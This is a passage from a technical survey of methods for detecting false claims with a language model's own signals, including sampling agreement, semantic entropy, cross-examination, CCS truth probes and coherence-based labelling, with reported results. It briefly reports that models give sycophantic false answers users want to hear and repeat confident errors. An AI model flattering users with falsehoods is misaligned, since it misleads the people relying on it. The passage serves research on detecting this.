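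Self-consistency requires a question, such as "What is the date of the Peace of Westphalia?" One samples several answers, with some randomness in the choice of each token, and measures how many agree:

agreement(a) = (number of samples that give answer a) / (number of samples).

Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022 as a way to choose the most frequent of several sampled answers. Ten samples might be "1648" four times, "in October 1648" twice, "24 October 1648" once, "1649" twice and "1684" once. Seven of the ten give the year 1648, so its agreement is 0.7. To judge the page, though, we need the agreement for 1684, which is 0.1.

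Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, designed it to allow for the many ways of expressing one idea. A program first groups answers that mean the same, for instance by testing whether each implies the other. If p(c) is the share of samples in group c, then

entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

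The entropy for the groups 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 is 0.80. Treating every wording as a separate answer would raise it to 1.47 and make the model look much less certain than it is. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed.

Entropy is calculated from the model's answers to a question, so it is 0.80 whether the page has 1648 or 1684. A filter therefore also has to compare the page with the sampled answers. It has to choose the question carefully too, because "Which treaty dates from 1684?" would produce a different set of answers than a question asking for the treaty's date.

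### Calibration

Scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the claims scored 0.9 are true. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the prompt had the right format.

Good calibration doesn't ensure that a filter can separate true claims from false ones, because calibration concerns averages. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 claims a 0.95 probability of being true, and 950 of them are true. The model is perfectly calibrated on these claims, yet the 50 false ones could all be popular myths. A filter that removes everything below 0.5 would keep all 50, and a threshold high enough to remove them would also remove the 950 true claims.

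### Results on claims from other sources

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested 18 methods on nine sets of claims, using three chat models with up to 8 billion parameters. Most methods used only the claim and the model. One simple method scored each claim by the probability of the whole sentence, which is the product of its token probabilities. Another method asked the model for a short explanation followed by "TRUE" or "FALSE". Its prompt included ten worked examples. These presumably had correct verdicts, which would count as a little external feedback.

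The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1, one of the small models, on five of the nine sets. The last column is for GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

| Claims | Sentence probability | Asking | Asking, with web search | Asking GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which country a city is in | 0.958 | 0.986 | 0.984 | 0.995 |
| Facts about companies | 0.749 | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.923 |
| Facts about famous and obscure subjects | 0.782 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.847 |
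| Real-world claims that people had fact-checked | 0.674 | 0.629 | 0.744 | 0.767 |
| Fact-checked claims in 25 languages | 0.535 | 0.519 | 0.733 | 0.628 |
| Average of all nine sets | 0.716 | 0.747 | 0.777 | 0.840 |

Asking the model was the best method for the three small models among those that used neither web search nor training. It averaged 0.72, compared with 0.69 for sentence probability. A probe trained on labeled claims averaged 0.73, the highest of any method without web search.

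The scores are highest on sentences that researchers generated from templates, such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland". Vazhentsev and colleagues suspect that these sets overstate how well the methods work, because earlier researchers used the same sets while designing the methods. The small models did much worse on claims that people actually make, which are closer to what a corpus contains. The set of real-world claims has only 349 items, so small differences within that row mean little. The models did poorly on claims in languages other than English partly because they refused to give a verdict in up to 58% of cases.

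Web search helped most on the claims people wrote, but it is external feedback, and some searches may have found the published fact-check. Without searching, GPT-4.1 did better than the small models on every set, so some of the small models' failures come from missing knowledge that a larger model has. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better still.

Probability scores are particularly unreliable for rare facts, because a rare name makes even a true sentence improbable. Vazhentsev and colleagues sorted subjects by Wikipedia page views and found that sentence probability failed on the least-viewed subjects and improved as subjects became more popular. Asking the model had its greatest advantage on the least-viewed subjects, and that advantage shrank for better-known ones.

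Claim-conditioned probability is a score meant to remove the effect of wording and topic, so that only the uncertain part of the claim counts. On average, it did no better than plain sentence probability. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 on Llama 3.1 to 0.49, about chance, on the smallest model.

Zhang and colleagues had even weaker results with an older model, Llama 2. They compared the probability of each sentence when it began with "It is true that" and when it began with "It is false that". On standalone statements, this method had an AUROC of 0.548, while a score based on average token probability reached 0.671. A model may therefore have information about a claim that a particular way of asking doesn't reveal.

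Asking the model also takes longer than computing sentence probability. On one graphics processor, Vazhentsev and colleagues measured about 0.03 seconds per claim for sentence probability, 0.25 seconds for asking, and 0.95 seconds for asking with search. At those speeds, one processor would need about a year to check a billion claims with sentence probability and about eight years by asking. Processing many claims at once would shorten both times.

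### Errors that repeat every time

Suppose a model has learned the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains, and gives that answer in ten out of ten samples. The agreement is 1 and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the same as if it had correctly named the capital of France every time. P(True) is likely to be high too, since it comes from the same model. Sampling more answers would not help, because they would all depend on what that model has learned and so would not be independent evidence.

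A base model that matches the frequencies in its corpus might instead give the myth in nine answers out of ten and the correction in one. The entropy rises to 0.33, which shows some disagreement. But the myth has an agreement of 0.9 and the correction only 0.1, so a filter that removes claims with low agreement would delete the neuroscientists' pages and keep the myth.

Farquhar and colleagues limit their method to confabulations, their term for wrong answers that the model produces arbitrarily. These answers vary between samples, as scattered errors vary across a corpus.

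In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse the scores are at detecting wrong answers that a model gives consistently. They took each model's most probable answer to a trivia or science question and sampled 15 more. If the answer was wrong and all 16 had the same meaning, they called it a self-consistent error. They tested how well each score separated correct answers from self-consistent errors and from other errors, using four models and two sets of questions.

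| Score | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |

Semantic entropy fails largely because Tan and colleagues selected errors that the model repeats every time it is asked. Correct answers sometimes vary, so the repeated errors can look more reliable than correct answers, which explains the values below 0.5. P(True) also gets worse on these errors, but it usually keeps some signal, so a model can doubt an answer that it would give every time. This result is more informative because it doesn't follow from how the errors were selected.

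Larger models make fewer errors that vary between samples. But in two model families ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly with size. Sampling therefore misses a larger share of errors as models grow.

Many of these errors are specific to one model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model repeated one. Asking a second model should therefore expose many confident mistakes, although the larger model probably also knew more. It would miss a myth that both models had learned. Tan and colleagues did not determine what causes the repeated errors.

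A model can also be confidently wrong on a question it can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then changed the text around them. One version had a child asking for help with a school project, and another described a student who only needed to pass a test. Some answers became wrong, and for 10% to 40% of these, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, 9% to 43%, across seven kinds of prompt.

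These percentages are shares of the model's wrong answers to questions it can answer, not of all its answers. They also exclude myths that the model has learned as the truth, because Simhi and colleagues kept only questions that it normally answered correctly. A plausible remedy for errors on such questions is to ask about the same claim in several different contexts, but it would not always work. With Llama on trivia questions, 27% of the confident errors that occurred under either prompt occurred under both, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen errors.

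Training a model as a chat assistant seems to make its certainty less useful. The base version of the Mistral model assigned a probability of 0.5 or higher to about 20% of its wrong answers, while the chat version assigned 0.9 or higher to about the same share. A base model may therefore provide better probabilities for a filter, even though a chat model follows instructions more easily.

### How often leading models guess

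A filter that asks for a verdict would ideally get "I don't know" when the model lacks the knowledge to judge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, created a test of this behavior for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, and lets the model decline to answer. The "hallucination rate" is

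wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions declined).

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, 20 wrongly and 4 partly correctly, and declines 16, its rate is 20/40 = 50%, because the rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer fully correctly. The share of all its answers that are wrong is lower, at 20/84, or about 24%.

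In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' October 2026 version of the test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate (4%), followed by Gemini 4 Carbon (11%).

Knowing more facts and recognizing the limits of that knowledge are evidently different abilities. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model at the time. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it got about 22% wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it answered fewer questions correctly, about 59%, but got only about 5% wrong.

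The rate treats every wrong answer as one that the model should have withheld, so it does not distinguish a guess from a falsehood that the model learned with confidence. A filter needs different remedies for the two. When a model guesses, its probabilities or varying answers may still reveal its uncertainty, but those signals may be absent when it has learned a falsehood.

### Asking the model to reconsider

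The studies of self-correction in the first section found that prompting alone does not reliably get a model to find its own mistakes, and that it can make reasoning worse. Reconsidering can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. If reconsidering fixes 30% of its wrong answers but spoils 10% of its right ones, it corrects 6 answers and spoils 8, so its score falls to 78.

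That evidence mostly concerns corrections, and it predates models trained to reason at length before answering. A filter only has to detect mistakes, which may be easier than correcting them. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of detecting false answers. The simplest was to ask the model whether it was sure. Another was cross-examination, in which the same model plays an examiner and a witness under different prompts. The examiner gets the claim and writes questions about it, which the witness answers. The examiner can ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds before deciding whether the claim is correct.

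These are the results for GPT-3 on trivia questions:

| Method | False claims caught | Share of rejected claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Asking whether it is sure | 19.8% | 80.3% |
| Low probability of the answer | 84.4% | 39.6% |
| Cross-examination | 64.6% | 81.6% |

About 26% of GPT-3's claims were false, so rejecting every claim would have been right about 26% of the time. The researchers also tuned the probability method's threshold on labeled data, which gave it an advantage. Across four sets of questions and two models, cross-examination caught 65% to 77% of false claims, while asking the model whether it was sure caught 18% to 36%.

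Cross-examination brings out knowledge that the model did not use in its first answer, without adding outside information. In one example, a model wrote that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to have a beard. When questioned further, it answered that beards were not common among Roman emperors and that no known records or paintings show Augustus with one. The examiner then rejected the claim.

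The same procedure could expose the brain myth if the examiner asked about the effects of strokes and gave the medical answer more weight than the myth. But the same model plays both roles, so an examiner that has learned the myth might explain the conflict away. Cohen and colleagues tested ordinary factual questions, where a false answer is less likely to be repeated on thousands of pages.

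## Looking for truth in the model's hidden activations

Even when a model repeats a myth in its answers, its activations may contain a signal that separates true claims from false ones. Researchers usually look for this signal by training a probe on labeled claims. Burns and colleagues developed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that trains a probe without labels. It relies on the logical rule that either a claim or its denial must be true, but not both.

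### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

Researchers first write each claim as a yes-or-no question followed by each possible answer, for example "Does the Peace of Westphalia date from 1684? Yes" and the same question followed by "No". They then run the model on both versions and record its activations at the last token of each.

One of the two versions ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and only one of them is true. The change of ending is the same for every claim, so one can largely remove its effect by subtracting the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and doing the same for the "No" versions.

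The next step is to fit a probe to the adjusted activations φ(x):

p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b),

where θ and b are the numbers to fit, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If p(yes) and p(no) are the probe's outputs for the two versions of a claim, the loss for that claim is

[p(yes) + p(no) − 1]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]².

The first term is zero when the outputs sum to one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalizes pairs in which neither output is close to zero.

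| p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

Fitting minimizes the average loss over all the claims and leaves the language model unchanged. The final score for a claim is the average of p(yes) and 1 − p(no), which is 0.1 in the first row and 0.9 in the second. Only the first row's score is right for the claim about 1684, but both rows have the same loss.

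### How well it worked

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. They report an average accuracy of 71.2% for CCS, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers without worked examples (zero-shot), after an adjustment that made each answer equally common.

These averages leave out one of the six models, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Including it would reduce the gain to about 1 point. Much of the gain comes from T5, whose accuracy rose from 58.8% to 71.5%. The average gain on the other four models was just under 2 points. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS did not find.

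CCS's accuracy also varied about half as much when the researchers reworded the prompt. A probe fitted only to Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, so it had not simply learned a quirk of the reviews.

In another test, the prompt began with absurd answers to unrelated questions, such as one saying the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect, so the unusual text may have caused the drop rather than the falsehoods.

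Most of the ten datasets consist of questions about a text in the prompt, such as whether a review is positive or what an article is about. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether CCS can detect falsehoods the model learned from its corpus.

### Where outside help enters

The loss does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave higher accuracy on the test set, but they also proposed a way to choose it without labels.

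Someone building a filter could use a little external feedback, looking up a few claims to decide which of the probe's two groups is mostly true. If the probe separates true from false claims with 80% accuracy, checking one claim gives the right answer 80% of the time, and taking the majority of five gives it about 94% of the time. If the probe's accuracy is 60%, checking five claims gives the right answer only 68% of the time.

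The researchers also used labels to balance each dataset so that each answer was correct half the time. Most claims in an ordinary corpus are presumably true, which affects the step that subtracts averages. Suppose the model represents truth as 1 and falsehood as −1. If half the claims are true, the average over the "Yes" versions is zero, and subtracting it changes nothing. If 95% of the claims are true, the average is 0.9, so subtracting it leaves true claims at 0.1 and false ones at −1.9.

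Nearly all the claims then lie close to the dividing line, where a little noise can push them across. A feature that splits the claims evenly would be easier to find than truth. Rewriting a random half of the claims as their negations could restore the balance without labels, but the probe might then detect whether a claim is negated rather than whether it is true.

### Other features with the same loss

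A more basic objection is that a division of the claims into two groups can achieve a low loss without separating true claims from false ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any such division can achieve a perfect loss.

Let h be 1 for claims with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. Now take a probe with p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is (h + 1 − h − 1)² = 0. The second is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The score for each claim is

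½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h,

so the probe has the best possible loss and sorts claims by their number of letters.

A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. One can make a probe match another division of the claims by replacing both of its outputs with one minus their value wherever its classification differs from that division. The sum of the outputs still differs from one by the same amount, so the first term stays the same. The second term can change slightly because it only rewards outputs near 0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used a corrected version that treats outputs near 0 and near 1 alike, which keeps the whole loss the same.

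The theorems show that such probes exist, but they don't show that fitting would find them. CCS normally uses a linear probe, which can only pick up features that the model represents along a direction in its activations. Tracking whether a claim has an even number of letters would do little to help a language model predict text, so the model probably has no direction for it. The practical risk comes from features that the model represents strongly (salient features) and that differ between the "Yes" and "No" versions.

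### Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In the prompt, they described Alice as an expert at judging reviews and wrote that everyone copies her answers. After each review, they added that Alice thought it was positive or negative, choosing between the two at random. One version of the prompt then ended with "I think it is positive" and the other with "I think it is negative".

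The probes classified the reviews well when the prompt left out Alice's opinion. When the prompt included it, they predicted her opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. Two simpler unsupervised methods failed in the same way.

Alice's opinion is identical in both versions of a prompt, so the probe can't satisfy the loss by detecting her opinion alone. The versions differ in whether the last word agrees with her. The researchers point out that the probe may only have detected whether the two words matched, in which case the experiment doesn't show that the model represented Alice's beliefs. The experiment still shows that a probe can find a different feature instead of the right answer.

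Irrelevant words had a similar effect. When half the prompts ended in "Banana" and the other half in "Shed", accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. A model fine-tuned to follow instructions was more resistant, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the probes' outputs matched it.

In another experiment, the prompt gave no opinion about the text, but its examples explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, followed Alice on these texts and answered correctly on other topics. Someone without labels could fit several probes and treat disagreement between them as a warning, but this would not have helped in the experiment where Alice stated her opinion, because the probes agreed there.

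In a training corpus, the most worrying feature a probe could track instead of truth is probably popular belief. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a model predicts internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and superstitions hold to be true. Suppose a probe tracks what most people believe and gives 0.9 for "Do people use only ten percent of their brains? Yes" and 0.1 for "No". A probe that tracks the truth might give 0.1 and 0.9. Both probes have a loss of 0.01, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor the one that tracks the truth.

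Burns suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model can represent a great many features, and representing the beliefs of many groups would be useful to it.

### Removing the distraction

One fix is to remove the effect of text that both versions of a prompt share. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) averages the activations of each prompt's two versions and groups prompts with similar averages. It then subtracts the means and adjusts the scale within each group instead of over the whole dataset.

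In the experiment with Alice, one group might contain all the prompts in which she thinks the review is positive. In that group, every version ending in "positive" agrees with her and every version ending in "negative" disagrees, so subtracting the group's averages removes agreement with Alice as a feature. The true sentiment still varies within the group, so the probe can find it.

The table gives accuracies for Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The last two rows use a set of true and false claims, many of them based on common misconceptions.

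| Prompts | CCS | CCS with grouping | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with random words | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Reviews with Alice's opinion | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| True-or-false claims | 66% | 65% | 81% |
| The same claims, with a careful professor | 76% | 76% | 81% |

Grouping removes much of the damage from the inserted text, but it does not help with the claims. Accuracy on the claims depends on the prompt, and was 10 points higher when the prompt attributed the answers to a professor instructed to avoid common myths. Farquhar and colleagues had found a similar effect with Chinchilla. Such instructions are not external feedback, but without labels there is no principled way to choose a prompt.

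Grouping is also unlikely to remove popular belief. One version of each claim gives the popular answer and the other gives the unpopular one, so the difference tends to cancel in the average. The method relies on the same cancellation to preserve truth.

Laurito and colleagues found the original problem less severe than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Only a few of their probes for Mistral followed Alice's stated opinion, although the distraction was stronger in other models. They could not reproduce the experiment about companies on any of the three models they tried.

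Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, explain why CCS tends to find salient features. They fitted probes to Llama 2 using each term of the loss alone. On statements about which country a city is in, the second term gave 98% accuracy and the first gave 70%. Outputs near 0 or 1 require activations that vary a lot along the probe's direction, so the second term favors strongly represented features. The first term alone tends to select directions along which the activations hardly vary. Both outputs are then close to 0.5, so they sum to one without distinguishing true statements from false ones.

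Their alternative looks for a direction along which the activations for the two versions nearly cancel, relative to how much the activations vary. Standard linear algebra gives this direction directly, so the result does not depend on random starting values. The calculation can also show that a dataset contains no single feature that changes between versions, which is a useful warning for someone without labels because CCS was unreliable on such datasets. Across 30 different starts, CCS averaged 99% on the city statements but only 54% on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

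On most datasets, the new method was about as accurate as CCS. Farquhar and colleagues had found that CCS agreed closely with a simpler method that takes the direction in which the two versions differ most, and concluded that the consistency rule contributes little. Schouten and Bloem found cases where the rule does matter. When they read the activations at the full stop that ends each city statement, the simpler method was 51% accurate, while CCS and their own method were both about 99% accurate. But their version of the consistency rule is no better than the original at separating truth from popular belief.

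### Why a truth direction might form

All these methods assume that the model represents truth along some direction. Training can reward this indirectly because falsehoods tend to cluster in text (see the first section).

In the small model that Ravfogel and colleagues built, each training text contains two facts, such as the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise random values replace both. A model that recognizes the first fact as false can therefore stop expecting the correct value for the second. If there are many possible values, this lowers its loss on the second fact by

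−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

The saving is 1 bit when half of the texts are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even with 99% true texts, the model developed a direction for truth after about 7,500 training steps, having memorized the facts within the first 1,000. It also developed one with 99.9% true texts, but not when every text was true.

The mechanism compares the value the model has memorized with the one in the text. If they match, their contributions to the activations largely cancel, which leaves a shorter vector than if they conflict. The network then rescales its activations to a standard length. After a match, this makes the memorized value for the next fact stand out more, so the model predicts it with more confidence.

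The behavior of Llama 3, a much larger model with 8 billion parameters, fits this account. It gave the correct answer about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Moving its activations along the truth direction restored some of that probability. The researchers used labeled sentences to find this direction.

Evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues examined news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Pairs of events from the same article were both marked as not having happened about twice as often as chance would predict. But an accurate article about two canceled concerts would also produce such a pair, so this is only indirect evidence that false statements cluster.

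In the small model, the "true" value is the one that appears most often in training. If 90% of the pages that mention the brain myth repeat it, the same mechanism would treat the myth as the memorized value and the correction as the mismatch. A truth direction that formed this way would classify the myth as true.

Models may be slightly better able to detect falsehoods if they distinguish between sources. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models group sources with similar habits into "personas", some more truthful than others. A model could then discount even a common claim if it came mainly from unreliable sources.

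They tested this with a small model trained on equations from several artificial sources. Each symbol had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers chose at random which to call true. They then tested the model on a source that had been truthful on three symbols, using a fourth symbol that the source had never used in training. The model gave the true answer if some sources in the training data were truthful on nearly every symbol. If each source was instead truthful on a different set of symbols, the model gave the false answer, apparently because the most similar source had been wrong about that symbol.

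Because the researchers had chosen the true meanings at random, the model learned which sources tend to agree rather than which meaning was true. Probes have a form of the same problem, since either end of a probe's scale could stand for truth.

Experiments on a larger model, Alpaca, give some support to the account. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned it on true answers to questions about misconceptions, and human judges then rated 58% of its answers to unrelated questions as truthful, up from 32%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia had no such benefit. On a separate set of misconceptions, the increase was only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. The results show that a few labels can affect many topics at once, but they don't show that a model can detect falsehoods without external feedback, because the fine-tuning answers were a form of it.

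Under this account, the brain myth would fall on the false side if it came mostly from sources that are wrong about other things, but on the true side if encyclopedias and newspapers repeat it too. Neither study tested where a direction found without labels would place a popular myth.

### Do truth probes carry over to new claims?

Most recent tests of truth probes use probes trained with labels. These tests indicate whether a single truth direction could work for a varied corpus, but they don't measure how well one can find such a direction without labels.

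In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on four chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on their simplest statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", separated true from false nearly perfectly from the fourth of 32 layers. The same probe's AUROC on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it ranked nearly all the false statements above the true ones. The probe worked on both kinds of statement in the middle layers.

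This matters when choosing a layer. A probe can look perfect on its training statements and still track something other than truth, which is harder to notice without labels. Negating some claims and checking that their scores reverse would catch this particular failure without labels.

Probes have more trouble with claims that take several steps to check. Probes trained on single facts also worked on statements that joined two facts with "and", but they did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Training on a two-city version raised the AUROC on the five-city version to only 0.57. A probe trained directly on the five-city version reached 0.82, so the information was present in the activations, but along a different direction. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic equations with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65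 on equations with three.

Asking the model "Is the following correct?" before each statement changed the directions considerably. For simple facts, the new directions were almost at right angles to the old ones. The question also helped probes trained on arithmetic work on facts. This fits a condition that Burns and colleagues had stated for CCS, that the model must actually judge a claim while processing the text, beyond being able to judge it. A model may not do this when it reads a corpus without being asked such a question.

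The kind of truth seems to matter less than the number of steps. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but they failed to detect sycophantic lies, which are false answers that users want to hear. A probe trained on all the types of data together worked on all of them. Probes carried over between ordinary truth and sycophancy much better in base models than in chat models, so a base model may be the better choice for a filter.

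Realistic claims are a harder test than template sentences. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bao and colleagues, whose probes generalized well to simple logical changes of a statement but less well to exam and trivia questions. They also cite Haller and colleagues, who found that probes became less reliable when they reworded statements. In the comparison by Vazhentsev and colleagues, a probe trained with labels did barely better than asking the model. On that evidence, reading the activations adds little for claims from other sources, even with labels.

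Adding a premise before a statement can also change the score a probe gives it, as Schouten and colleagues showed in 2025. A filter that scores claims in their original paragraphs might therefore give the same sentence different scores on different pages. Rewriting each claim to stand alone, as in the search for contradictions, would avoid this.

Finally, many sentences in a corpus are neither true nor false, such as opinions, questions and statements about people who do not exist. CCS has no suitable output for them. If a probe gives 0.1 to both versions of "Chess is more beautiful than Go", the loss is 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65, compared with 0.01 if it gives 0.9 to one version and 0.1 to the other. Training therefore pushes the probe to classify such sentences as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argued in 2025 for probes with more than two categories, but training those requires labels.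 Someone using CCS would have to remove these sentences beforehand.

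## Choosing the most coherent set of labels

A prompt or a probe scores each claim separately. Another approach is to label many claims at once and look for the set of labels that fits together best. Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025) proposed this kind of joint prediction for language and image models. Wen and colleagues developed Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for such a set. The hope is that labels that all follow one concept, such as truth, are easier to predict from each other than labels that mix several concepts.

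### How the search works

ICM gives a set of labels D the score

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D).

P is mutual predictability. To compute it, Wen and colleagues leave out each example in turn, prompt the model with all the other examples and their labels, and record the probability that the model gives to the missing label. P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so it is 0 if the model predicts every label with certainty and negative otherwise. I is the number of inconsistencies, meaning pairs of labels that break a logical rule. The constant α sets the balance between P and I. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50 and lower it to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many labels.

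A thousand claims have 2^1000 possible sets of labels, so ICM builds up one set step by step:

1. Pick eight examples, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, preferably one that the rule connects to an example with a label. The search can also return to an earlier example and reconsider it.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable given the current labels.
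4. If this contradicts another label, try every consistent combination for the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Accept the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by d, accept it with probability e^(−d/T).

The "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls during the search. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. In a test with 128 examples, ICM needed two to four steps per example on average.

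### A worked example

Suppose the dataset contains four claims:

1. The Edict of Nantes is older than the Peace of Westphalia.
2. The Peace of Westphalia is older than the Edict of Nantes.
3. The Treaty of Tordesillas is older than the Peace of Augsburg.
4. The Peace of Augsburg is older than the Treaty of Tordesillas.

The first and third are true, and the rule is that exactly one claim in each pair can be true. With invented but plausible probabilities, the scores are:

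| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | α·P | Inconsistencies | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, false, true, false | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| false, true, false, true | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.80 | −44.6 | 4 | −48.6 |

The formula counts each contradictory pair in both orders, so two pairs give four inconsistencies. The correct labels rank first with or without the rule.

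But language models also copy simple patterns. After three claims labeled "true", a model might give "true" a probability of 0.95 for the fourth, whatever the claim. The value of α·P for the last row, "everything true", then rises to −10.3. Subtracting the four inconsistencies lowers the score to −14.3, which is still higher than the score of the correct labels. With α at 50, the penalty is too small to change the result, so the repairs in step 4 have to exclude this solution. Wen and colleagues likewise found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions.

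Without the consistency rule, the search almost always gave every example the same label on one dataset, but rarely did so on another. The wording of the rule matters too. For mathematics problems, it only forbids two different answers from both being true, so labeling every answer false would satisfy it.

### Results on three tasks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on base models from the Llama 3 family, using three tasks. The models judged solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K, judged answers to TruthfulQA questions, which people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and decided which of two chatbot responses in Alpaca was more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on each set of labels and measured its accuracy on new examples. The table also shows the accuracy of the base model with no examples in the prompt, and of Contrast-Consistent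 Search (CCS), the unsupervised probe from the previous section.

| Task | No examples | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels from ICM | Labels from people or an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

ICM nearly matched the answer key on the first two tasks and beat human labels on the third, Alpaca. Those labels came from one annotator per example, while the test answers were the majority view of four people, so ICM did better than individual annotators at predicting the consensus.

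On TruthfulQA, starting from eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately, because later steps can correct early mistakes.

Larger models benefited more. On TruthfulQA, ICM did moderately worse than the answer key for a model with 8 billion parameters and about as well for one with 70 billion. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train models that score chatbot responses. With 5,000 pairs of responses, the average result on a standard test was 0.69 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.79 for the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. Sonnet's average was still higher with production-quality human labels.

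Greater size would not solve the poem task from the first section, because the preference for poems that mention the sun was arbitrary. Labels based on whether a poem mentions the sun would presumably be easy to predict from each other, but so would labels based on ordinary ideas of a good poem. A high score therefore doesn't show which concept the labels are based on.

### Outside help in the consistency rule

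People give ICM the wording of the task and the consistency rule, neither of which normally counts as external feedback here. The TruthfulQA experiment is an exception, according to *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026).

Wen and colleagues say they used the same rule for TruthfulQA as for mathematics. Shrivastava and colleagues report that the TruthfulQA experiment instead grouped the answers by their correct labels, so two answers to the same question had to get the same label if their correct labels matched and opposite labels if they didn't.

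For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government. Four of the answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and the answer key marks all four as false. The rule requires all four to get the same label, either true or false. A model that has learned that London is a capital can therefore label Saint Petersburg correctly, even if it has learned nothing about Saint Petersburg. The four answers also contradict each other, which makes "all true" less likely to be chosen.

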